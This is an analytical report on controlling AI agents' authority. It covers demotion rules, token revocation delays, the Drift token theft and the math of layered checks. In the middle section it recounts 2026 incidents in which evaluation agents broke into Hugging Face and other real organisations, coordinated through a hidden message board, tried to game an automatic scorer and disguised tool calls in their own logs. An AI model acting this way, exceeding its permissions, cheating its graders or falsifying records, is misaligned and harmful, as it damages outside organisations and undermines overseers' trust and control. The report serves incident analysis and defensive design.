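Shihab and colleagues simulated 100 runs in which an agent's condition worsened for 20 intervals and then improved. When the decline was sudden, TRAP restricted the agent immediately, while the symmetric rule took 2 intervals. TRAP also restored some authority sooner, after about 11 intervals of recovery instead of 17. When the decline took 5, 10 or 20 intervals, TRAP left the agent with more authority than its score supported for an average of 18.9, 18.2 and 15.9 of the 20 intervals respectively, compared with about 10 under the symmetric rule. On the two slowest declines, TRAP never did better than a policy that set the agent's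 level at the start and never changed it.

These results come from made-up signals. No real agent took part, the levels carried no actual permissions, and nobody has calibrated the weights. But the failure under slow decline follows directly from the rules, so it doesn't depend on any of this. The rules also allow two agents with the same score to hold different levels. In one test, two agents both ended at 0.536, but one held level 0 and the other level 3 because their histories differed.

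### Catching a slow decline

Comparing the score with a longer history would catch the decline in the example. If TRAP compared each score with the highest of the previous five intervals, the drop would reach 0.118 at interval 2. The agent would fall to level 2 then and to level 1 at interval 4. But if the same decline were spread over 20 steps, the score would fall by only 0.074 in any five intervals, less than the 0.10 needed to restrict the agent. A longer comparison would catch slower declines, but it would also make ordinary fluctuations more likely to add up to 0.10 and restrict a healthy agent.

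A rule based on the score itself, rather than how fast it changes, has no such gap. TRAP could keep its immediate response to a sharp drop and also demote any agent whose score stays below the bottom of its level for three intervals. In the example, this would take effect at interval 3. Shihab and colleagues suggest a fallback of this general kind but haven't tested it. AWS already demotes an agent when its score reaches the bottom of its level, and requires a score 5 points above that boundary for promotion, so that an agent near the boundary doesn't keep switching levels.

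Another option is to count failures directly. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for agents that repair computer networks, demotes an agent for one category of incident when its failure rate in that category passes a limit within a set period. Weber and Taneja do the same with the rate at which people correct the agent, and require a person to authorise any promotion after a demotion. Their promotion rule is flawed because it requires a lower correction rate than three periods earlier, so read literally, an agent that never needed correcting could never be promoted.

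For ordinary payments, the company could use both kinds of trigger and also compare the agent's current condition with its condition when it was last promoted, a baseline that stays fixed even if the agent drifts slowly. None of these checks would have stopped the $40,000 payment, because the agent was behaving normally and the failure would have appeared in the record only when the supplier complained.

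An agent's authority can go out of date while a payment it prepared waits for the day's batch. To catch this, Shajari numbers each version of the authority. If the agent prepares a payment under version 41 and the company then demotes the agent, the current version becomes 42, and the payment system rejects the payment because the numbers differ. Shajari has tried this only with a simulated stockbroker, and it works only if the last system before the money leaves compares the numbers.

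## How quickly can an agent's authority be withdrawn?

When a company demotes its accounts-payable agent, the payment system, the ledger and the email server all have to act on the decision. Until they do, the agent can keep working with the tokens it already holds. Revocation is the withdrawal of an agent's credentials or authority before they would have expired. The exposure window is the time between the agent's first harmful act and the moment it can no longer act. It has three parts:

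- Detection lasts from the first harmful act until an alert.
- Decision lasts from the alert until a person or a rule orders the revocation.
- Propagation lasts from the order until the last system refuses the agent's requests.

An agent that makes r calls a second can make up to r × (detection + decision + propagation) calls between the start of a problem and the moment the withdrawal takes effect, where the three terms are times in seconds.

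### How the order reaches the payment system

The simplest method is to stop renewing the agent's access token and wait for it to expire. The company also has to revoke any refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the agent can exchange for new access tokens. Many receiving systems check tokens offline, verifying the signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server. Offline checks are fast, but they accept a 60-minute token until it expires, even if the company has since withdrawn the agent's authority.

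Shorter token lifetimes reduce the delay in withdrawing authority but make agents depend more on the authorization server. A ten-minute outage would stop about one agent in six if tokens last 60 minutes, and all of them if tokens last five minutes.

Another OAuth standard, token introspection, removes the wait. The payment system checks with the authorization server on every call that the token is still active, so a revocation takes effect at the agent's next call. But 1,000 agents making two calls a second would generate 2,000 checks a second, and payments would stop whenever the server didn't respond. If the payment system reuses each result for 30 seconds to reduce the load, a revoked agent calling twice a second can make up to 60 more calls.

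The authorization server can also notify receiving systems of changes. The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* maintains a standard for this, the Shared Signals Framework, which became a final specification on 2 September 2025. The payment system first opens an event stream with the server. When the company revokes the agent, the server sends a short signed message through the stream with the agent's name and the type of event. The payment system verifies the signature and applies its own policy.

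*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the types of event. It covers "human or robotic users", so it can apply to agents. One event reports the end of a session, another a change to a credential such as a certificate, and a third a new risk level of low, medium or high. The receiving system decides how to respond. After a high-risk event, for example, the payment system could hold the agent's payments while the ledger still let it read invoices.

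Events don't always arrive quickly. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a July draft, lets receiving systems accept pushed events or, by default, request them at intervals. A payment system that requests events every five minutes could keep accepting a revoked agent for that long, just as it could with a five-minute token. The draft sets no maximum delivery time, and a product can comply without supporting risk-level events. A company should therefore revoke a test agent and time how long each system takes to reject it.

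The company can also block the agent at a gateway. This takes effect at the next call and needs no cooperation from the receiving systems, but it doesn't affect calls that bypass the gateway.

Stopping the agent's process ends its current work as well, but the software that runs the agent may treat this as a crash and restart it. SPIRE would then issue a fresh certificate because the new copy still matches the rule. Stopping the process also erases anything it held only in memory. If investigators may need that data, pausing the process and removing its network access is better.

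### Two calls a second

Suppose an agent makes two calls a second and the company needs 15 minutes to detect a problem. The agent can make 1,800 calls before the alert. This table adds the propagation delay and assumes that the company decides instantly:

| Method | Longest propagation delay | Calls during propagation | Calls including detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, checked offline | 60 minutes | 7,200 | 9,000 |
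| 5-minute token, checked offline | 5 minutes | 600 | 2,400 |
| Event pushed to the receiving system | 10 seconds | 20 | 1,820 |
| Introspection at every call | Until the next call | 0 | 1,800 |

The figures for tokens are maximums. If the order comes at a random moment, half of the token's lifetime will remain on average.

Detection accounts for most of the delay when it takes longer than propagation, which in this example is true for any token that lasts less than 15 minutes. Replacing 60-minute tokens with five-minute ones prevents up to 6,600 calls. Replacing the five-minute tokens with a ten-second push prevents up to 580 more, slightly fewer than the company would prevent by detecting the problem five minutes sooner.

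Deciding to revoke an agent's authority also takes time. If an analyst needs 20 minutes to read the alert and order the revocation, the agent can make another 2,400 calls. A Cloud Security Alliance survey found that detecting and responding to agent incidents takes hours and even days. Okta's survey *Global CISO Insights 2026* found that an average of 26% of organisations could revoke an agent's access within minutes, compared with 50% of those that Okta rated as advanced. Okta sells identity management, so it benefits from the comparison.

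Few of an agent's calls may be harmful, but one payment was enough to lose the $40,000. Revocation can only limit what happens after the first harmful act. In accounts payable, the daily batch protects the company better than a faster event stream. If the batch leaves at 17:00, the company has almost eight hours to cancel a payment the agent prepared at 9:02.

But if the first sign of trouble is a complaint from the supplier four weeks later, the agent will have made about 4,000 payments by then. A 60-minute token would allow only about 25 more.

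### How many companies could intervene

Much of the available data on this comes from vendors. Netskope's *AI Risk and Readiness Report 2026* (2026) is a vendor-backed survey of 1,253 security and IT professionals. It asked whether their organisation could prevent a risky action by an AI, such as an agent deleting a code repository, before it happened:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes | 9% |
| Some actions, but not all | 24% |
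| No, they would see it only in the logs afterwards | 35% |
| No, they can't see what agents do | 32% |

Netskope, which sells real-time security controls, presents these results as showing that 91% of organisations discover an agent's action only after it has happened. This overstates the problem, because the 91% includes the 24% that can block some actions. The percentages also cover all respondents, including the 34% that used agents only in experiments and the 10% that prohibited them, so some of those who answered "no" may have had no working agent to stop.

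The survey suggests that many companies would need a person to notice a problem in the logs before they could start revoking a token. It doesn't measure how quickly anyone can revoke one, because the question is about preventing an action.

### The Salesloft Drift tokens

In August 2025, an attacker used stolen OAuth tokens to take data from companies that used Drift, an AI website chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft. The tokens let Drift access other services, including the customer databases that companies keep with Salesforce. SC Media reported that the attack affected more than 700 organisations.

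The dates in this table come mainly from *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* by Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google (2025), from Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, and from Cloudflare (2025), one of the affected customers.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March to June | The attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, and then took the tokens from Drift's cloud systems |
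| 8 August | The thefts from Salesforce customers began |
| 9 August | The attacker used other Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 17 August | The attacker exported Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes |
| 18 August | The last known date of the Salesforce thefts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare |
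| 28 August | Google confirmed the email access and announced that it had revoked those tokens |
| 5 September | Salesloft took Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift came back online |

Salesloft said it detected the problem on 20 August and revoked the Salesforce tokens the same day. Detection therefore took 12 days, while the decision and propagation together took less than one. The revocation came three days after the attacker had finished with Cloudflare, so faster propagation would not have saved Cloudflare's data. Earlier detection might have, because the attacker had been exploring its Salesforce records since 12 August.

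The first revocation was also too narrow. The 20 August notice told customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce that they weren't affected. The email tokens may have stayed valid for another eight days. Salesloft couldn't revoke the API keys that some customers used to connect Drift to other services, so it asked those customers to do it themselves.

The stolen data contained further credentials, which revoking Drift's tokens did not disable. Larsen and colleagues observed the attacker looking for cloud access keys and passwords, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the text of its support cases. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of any of them. Salesloft's first notice didn't reveal that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025), so customers who read it had little reason to start searching for exposed credentials.

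The attacker could use the tokens because the services accepted them from any network address. According to Clari/Salesloft, all genuine Drift traffic should have come from a known list of addresses, and the attacker's traffic did not. Cloudflare now recommends restricting connections to approved addresses and tying sessions to the original client. Either measure can make a copied token useless before anyone detects the theft.

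### What a revocation can miss

In the Drift case, the attacker used copies of tokens, so stopping the chat agent's process would not have stopped the thefts. Stopping an agent inside a company can also leave some access open.

Suppose the accounts-payable agent has asked the treasury agent to make a payment. The treasury agent has its own token, issued by the token exchange, and a system that checks this token offline will accept it even after the company revokes the accounts-payable agent's token. The payment may already be in the day's batch, which will go out without further action by either agent unless the batch software checks Shajari's version numbers.

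A company can also forget that an agent exists. The Paypers describes a Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the vendor Token Security, that uses the term "retirement debt" for agents that outlive their purpose and keep their credentials. A company that has forgotten such an agent holds a key to its payment system won't know to revoke that key in an emergency.

### Revoking a whole chain

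The token-exchange standard leaves it to each company whether revoking one token also revokes the tokens that came from it. To cascade a revocation through a delegation chain, the authorization server has to record which token each new one came from. The company can then proceed in this order:

1. Mark the accounts-payable agent as revoked, so that the server refuses to renew or exchange any of its tokens. This comes first because otherwise the agents could get new tokens while the company was cancelling the old ones.
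2. Follow the server's records from the agent's tokens to every token that came from them, including those of agents further down the chain.
3. Revoke all of these tokens and send an event to every system that accepts them.
4. Use the trace to find the jobs that the agents have queued, and cancel them.
5. Check the receiving systems' logs for requests that succeeded after the revocation, since any such request means that the company missed something.

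Without this process, a chain can outlive the token it started from. Suppose every token lasts 60 minutes and the server checks only the signature and expiry time when it exchanges one. If the company revokes the first agent just after it gets a token, a second agent could still exchange that token almost an hour later, and a third agent could exchange the new token almost an hour after that. The chain would work for nearly three hours, enough for about 21,600 calls at two calls per second. If the server never lets a new token outlive the one it came from, the whole chain expires within the first hour.

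The company also has to decide how much of the chain to revoke. The treasury agent may be making payments for other clerks, and revoking its identity would stop those too. Revoking only the tokens from Maria's run is less disruptive. This is enough if the treasury agent just received a bad request, but not if the supplier's email has also reached the agent's notes, because the false account could then turn up in other runs.

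Revoking a chain is harder when it crosses several companies' systems. Booth and colleagues list key revocation as an open question and mention SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across systems, as a possible way to revoke agents' identities. But deleting an agent's account doesn't necessarily cancel a token that another system checks offline.

### What the company can undo

After cutting the agent off, the company still has to deal with what the agent has already done:

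| What the agent did | What the company can do |
|---|---|
| Prepared a payment that is still in the batch | Cancel it |
| Sent a payment | Ask the bank to recall it, which may fail |
| Changed an invoice in the ledger | Restore the earlier version and check any payments based on the changed one |
| Wrote a false account number in its notes | Delete the note and every note derived from it |
| Sent a supplier a wrong statement | Send a correction |
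| Sent confidential data to an outsider | Replace any passwords or keys in it and warn the people affected, because nobody can take the data back |

How quickly a company needs to withdraw an agent's authority depends on how easily it can undo the agent's actions. It can correct a wrong ledger entry a week later, so a token that expires after 60 minutes may be good enough for an agent that only edits the ledger. For payments and outgoing data, the company should check each request when it arrives, or delay the action long enough to cancel it.

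### Stopping halfway

An agent often makes several changes that belong together. Suppose the accounts-payable agent marks an invoice as paid, and the company revokes its token a second later, before it has created the payment. Nobody then pays the supplier, because the ledger shows the invoice as paid. If the agent creates the payment first, the invoice still looks unpaid when the token is revoked, and the agent that takes over may pay it again.

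Software engineers have standard remedies for this. The ledger and the payment system can treat the two changes as a single transaction, so that both happen or neither does. Where that isn't possible, every payment can carry a unique number based on the invoice, and the payment system can reject a second payment with the same number.

The company also needs somebody to finish or reverse the work the agent left incomplete. It shouldn't give the revoked agent a few more minutes to do this, because the agent may be the source of the problem. A separate program with its own credential can list the incomplete tasks for a clerk. The company should test this process before an emergency by revoking the agent's authority at different points in a trial task.

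### Revoking the wrong agent

Faster revocation is less useful if the alerts are usually false. Let p be the chance that an alert is true, L the loss that stopping the agent would prevent, and C the cost of stopping a harmless agent. Stopping it is worthwhile on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

Suppose stopping the agent on a false alert costs $500 in staff time and late fees, and stopping it on a true alert saves $40,000. The company should then stop the agent if the alert has more than about a 1.2% chance of being true. Holding one payment for a clerk to check might cost only $2, so if that prevents the same loss, it is worthwhile at any chance above 0.005%. An alert that is true one time in 200 (0.5%) therefore justifies holding the payment but not stopping the agent.

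Holding a payment is the mildest response and worth automating, because software can do it immediately while a person considers whether to revoke the agent's authority. In the survey reported by The Paypers, only 11% of respondents automatically block an agent that exceeds its scope, while 38% require human approval.

Automatic revocation also lets attackers cause disruption. Someone who knows which phrases set off the alarm could send them to the company's inbox on the last day of the month and stop all its payments. The company can reduce this risk by holding only the payments that depend on the suspicious email.

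Revoking access broadly can disrupt legitimate work even when the danger is real. During the Drift investigation, Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main product as a precaution, although Salesloft reported no evidence of malicious activity in it. Customers could no longer import Salesforce records or synchronise changes between the two systems, and their sales forecasts were unavailable or out of date. Salesloft's own AI agents kept running, but they relied on Salesforce data from before the disconnection. Salesforce restored the connection on 7 September, as SecurityWeek reported, but customers had to reconcile the two sets of records before they could synchronise them again.

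## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show about these checks?

In the Drift attack, a thief used an agent's tokens. The agent incidents that AI developers disclosed in 2026 involved no thief, because the agents themselves entered systems they had no permission to enter. Three of these incidents have enough known dates to compare:

| Incident | Act | Discovery | Containment | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
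| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, from Hugging Face's side | 11–13 July | By 13 July, hour unknown | 13 July | 16 July |
| The same incident, from OpenAI's side | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic models in three organisations | From April, exact dates unknown | 23–24 July | Unknown for each run; all cyber evaluations stopped on 23 July | 27 July to the organisations, 30 July to the public |
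| OpenAI agent on an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August, day unknown | Unknown | 10 September to the government, public date unknown |

Hugging Face has two rows because it ended the intrusion on its own systems before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

### What OpenAI saw before the attack

Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether an agent can attack a program through a specific flaw. The agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get, in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Some of these were probably impossible, and many agents given such tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

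METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day in August, lists several earlier signs:

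- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the internal network. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and recognised the improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed an internal service, responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and put a rebuilt version online the next day.

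The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how significant the message board was. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again early on 8 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

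The response on 5 July treated the problem as one of credentials and a faulty service. But the agents were trying to get a passing score by any available means, and new credentials did not change that. OpenAI later found that this kind of behaviour had increased during training, which had sometimes rewarded it.

### What stopped the attack

The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's live systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Once they could run their own code on one machine there, they gained administrative access to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

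According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring software used a language model to sort security alerts, and the combination of several signals exposed the intrusion. Hugging Face could have detected it sooner, because noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that several layers of security had produced signals, but nobody had raised their severity as they should have. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. The last action it recovered was at 14:14 UTC, about 58 hours after the first theft of data.

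Much of the activity had already ended by then. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs but doesn't know which. Some of the remaining agents found that their stolen keys no longer worked. One of them mistook the errors for an overloaded service and decided to wait, still intending to continue.

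OpenAI discovered its own role later, and partly by accident. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls from further agent activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, explains that OpenAI learned of its role when it heard that the credentials had already been revoked. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

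OpenAI got the alert more than eight days after the first theft of data and began stopping the runs five and a half hours later. Detection therefore made up about 97% of OpenAI's delay, even though the first relevant alert was three weeks old.

### Reconstructing the attack

Hugging Face and METR reconstructed the attack from different records. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's summary of about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face recovered many of these actions from the agents' own logs and matched them with its own platform logs. The agents' logs were on an outside machine that the agents had been using as a base, and Hugging Face got them only because it reached that machine while stopping the intrusion.

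The logs were also difficult to read. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then used an open model on its own computers. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the logged events were also full of agents' monologues and test code that resembled malicious software.

METR had access to the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. The transcripts had start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR estimated those and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. It also traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded from this that its transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the relevant activity on the board.

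These two sets of records led to different explanations of the agents' motive, either of which was consistent with the actions alone. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the reasoning, concluded that most wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make a cheated answer look legitimate. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way, but OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

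The belief about the scorer also damaged the record, because an agent that expects to be judged by its trace has a reason to alter it. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had made a tool call appear to be something other than what ran. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI means different runs or different logs.

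METR's account also has weaknesses. Its investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. There was too much text to read by hand, so they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. METR caught the model making errors and says it might not have noticed if the model had lied. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it.

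### Anthropic's transcripts and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Anthropic's models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

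Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Neither company noticed, nor did the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach.

Each incident ended differently:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised in every run that the system was real, but this never made it stop. Anthropic names nothing else that stopped it.
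- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. The package registry's own security software removed it after about an hour. By then the model had obtained a security company's credentials, which it used to get further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model entered a third organisation, concluded that the target was real and stopped by itself.

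Anthropic had the transcripts all along and found all three incidents within a day of starting to look. By then, at least 85 days had passed since the earliest incidents, and almost none of that delay was due to the difficulty of the search. Only about one run in 23,500 was affected, but a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless runs would have produced about 141 false alerts over the whole collection, few enough for a team to read.

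Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's goals don't match what people want. This is reasonable for the model that stopped, and partly for Mythos 5, which had convinced itself that it was in a simulation. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which decided in two of its four runs that the real company must be part of the exercise. That belief was mistaken, but it was also convenient for a model trying to finish a task.

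Much less is known about the third case. An OpenAI agent was active on an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event and 10 to 40 days after learning of it. The dates show a long delay, but not which record led to the discovery or what stopped the agent, so we can't tell from this case which check would have worked.

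### Would better identity evidence have helped?

OpenAI's report shows that many agents shared one credential for the internal service and used credentials belonging to other people. For example, they found 14 Hugging Face users' tokens in a public dataset. A system that received one of these tokens would have identified a genuine token with a real owner. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the agents relied heavily on exposed service credentials once they could run code.

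The remaining conclusions are inferences. If each agent had had a separate credential, responders could have seen how many agents were using the service to communicate. Separate credentials would not necessarily have prevented the communication, because each agent would still have had permission to use the service. Tokens that work only with a key held by their owner would have been useless to an agent that found them in a public dataset.

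Better identity evidence would have helped Anthropic little. The models ran under the correct names in the intended test, and Anthropic could have confirmed both facts without learning where the models' connections went.

### Would behaviour or provenance have shown it?

Behavioural monitoring detected OpenAI's agents on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but in June the responders made the wrong decision. They may have understood the alert but underestimated it because probing a network looks normal in a test of hacking skill. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If that rule had covered the 27 June alert, the run would have paused, because the alert was true. SANS similarly recommends that each agent have a named human owner and that somebody have the authority to shut it down without asking first.

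In both laboratories' cases, a simpler check for successful connections to unapproved outside addresses would probably have worked better than any baseline. If an agent is supposed to have no internet access, one such connection is a clear violation, and software can look for it without knowing how the agent normally behaves. OpenAI allowed some of its test agents limited access through approved services, so its rule would have needed a precise list of exceptions. Anthropic says that testing every path to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped it find its problem sooner.

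Provenance is relevant because OpenAI's agents influenced each other. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments, directly or through others, from a single coordinating agent. The agents may have treated such messages as instructions, much as an accounts-payable agent might follow a paragraph in a supplier's email. Provenance labels would have marked the messages as untrusted only if OpenAI had labelled the service according to who could write to it. Labels also wouldn't explain the first agent, which started the board without a message from anyone.

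In Anthropic's case, labels might even have been misleading. The models' most damaging false belief, that they had no internet access, came from Anthropic's own prompt, which any labelling scheme would have given the highest level of trust.

### Would somebody have acted on the traces?

The traces contained the clearest evidence. OpenAI's agents wrote openly about cheating, and METR found that they tried to alter the record of their actions but didn't seem interested in altering their reasoning. OpenAI already used models to monitor reasoning, but mainly for its internal coding agents and not for research tests like this one. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

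That claim is about a system OpenAI improved after it knew what to look for. METR did not test it, because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the agreed scope of its investigation. An alert also has to lead to action, and the 27 June alert did not stop the run.

The reports show that both laboratories had enough evidence in their own records to discover the problem before outsiders forced them to address it. Separate credentials, source labels or earlier monitoring might have prevented the harm, but nobody has published a rerun of the incidents with those checks in place.

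### How far these cases apply to an ordinary company

The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents happened in developers' own tests. The agents had instructions to attack something, and the developers had removed safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, its production software and instructions made the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside the task. No outside group has confirmed that figure, but the incident rate in these tests is not a sound estimate of the rate for an office agent.

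There are also very few cases, and they became public because a developer looked for them and chose to publish them. Anthropic searched its transcripts only after OpenAI's disclosure. A developer that keeps no transcripts, or never reads them, would have nothing to disclose, so a clean public record is weak evidence of safe agents. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out in *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry.

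Independent investigation would make such cases more informative. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to examine questions such as whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months. METR's work at OpenAI covered neither question and focused almost entirely on 7 to 13 July, after most of the early warnings.

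An alert that an agent is probing the network would be much easier to act on at a company with an accounts-payable agent than at a laboratory running a hacking test. An agent that pays invoices has no innocent reason to probe the network, whereas an agent in a hacking test might be doing its job. The company loses this advantage when the harmful act is an ordinary payment.

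## How much assurance does adding more checks provide?

Companies often respond to an incident by adding another check. This follows the principle of defence in depth, which means protecting a system with several layers so that one can fail without causing harm. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to this principle in their published approaches to safety. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that everyone recommends layers without working out how much protection each one adds.

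### Four checks that each miss one fraud in five

Suppose the accounts-payable company has four checks on its agent's payments, and each misses 20% of the harmful ones. If the checks fail independently, a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely. The share that all four miss is then

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16%

Now suppose that a single cause defeats all four checks in 10% of cases. Each check still misses 20% overall, so it must miss about 11.1% of the other cases (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.2). The share that all four miss becomes

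0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111⁴ ≈ 0.1001, or about 10%

That is more than 60 times as many harmful payments. Testing each check alone would give the same 20% in both situations, so it couldn't reveal the difference.

Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. They often measure it with a beta factor, the share of one component's failures whose cause also makes the others fail. Here it is 50%, because the common cause accounts for half of each check's misses. Even a beta factor of 5% would raise the combined miss rate from 0.16% to 1.1%.

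More checks also mean more wrong refusals. Suppose each check wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate payments, again independently of the others. If a payment must pass all four, the company refuses 1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8% of its legitimate payments.

| Number of checks | Harmful payments missed, if independent | Harmful payments missed, with the common cause | Legitimate payments refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 2% |
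| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 4% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10% | 7.8% |
| 8 | 0.0003% | 10% | 14.9% |

With the common cause, going from four checks to eight stops almost no additional fraud but nearly doubles the wrong refusals, from about 16 to 30 a day if there are 200 payments a day. If a clerk needs three minutes for each refusal, eight checks create about an hour and a half of work a day, nearly all of it on legitimate payments because fraud is rare.

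The clerk can also become a common cause of failure, because every held payment goes to the same person. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) therefore includes the reviewer's capacity and error rates in its model of layered defences. If four independent checks hold 99.84% of fraudulent payments and the clerk wrongly releases 10% of those, 1 − 0.9984 × 0.9 ≈ 10.1% of fraudulent payments still go through. Extra checks would make this worse if the added work made the clerk less careful.

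### How independent are real checks?

Without measurements, the result depends heavily on which formula somebody chooses. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, expects layers that all interpret the meaning of a message to fail together. It adjusts for this with a rule of thumb:

P = P(independent)^(1 − ρ) × P(worst layer)^ρ

Here ρ runs from 0 for independent layers to 1 for layers that always fail together. With ρ at 0.5, the four checks would miss 1.8% of harmful payments, compared with 10% under a beta factor of 50%. Both assumptions could be described as "half correlated", but the miss rate is more than five times as high under the beta factor.

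Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap for checks on agents' actions. The test used 1,119 proposed actions with known right answers, of which 560 were harmful and should have been blocked. The checks were a set of 174 text-matching rules and four AI models acting as judges. These are the results for two of the pairs:

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, as measured |
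|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent checks:

n = ln(share missed by all) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the checks' own miss rates. For the two judges, n is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3, so the second judge adds about a third of what an independent one would. For the rules and the judge, n is about 2.

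Using a second judge from another vendor helped little. Yang added a DeepSeek judge and paired it with each of the other judges, and each pair was equivalent to only 1.3 to 1.4 independent checks. A company that already has an AI judge would probably gain more from a different kind of check, such as looking up the account in the supplier file.

The rules still missed 53% of the harmful actions in one group of cases, mostly about cloud systems, that they weren't written to cover. Yang also tried the checks on 558 risky commands collected by another team. Every check missed most of them, and the misses of the rules and the judges overlapped much more than in the main test. Even in the main test, the estimates were too uncertain to establish that the misses were independent, although Yang detected no correlation between them. Tests that use only fixed attacks also overstate how well defences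 work against attackers who adapt.

### Hard cases are a common cause too

Checks can fail together even if they share no software, data or staff, because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose half of all fraudulent emails are crude and half are well made. Each check misses 5% of the crude ones and 35% of the well-made ones, which is still 20% overall. If the checks are independent within each group, all four miss

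0.5 × 0.05⁴ + 0.5 × 0.35⁴ ≈ 0.75%

This is almost five times the 0.16% from simple multiplication. Yang couldn't determine from the data how much of the judges' overlap comes from hard cases. Estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and defined a miss.

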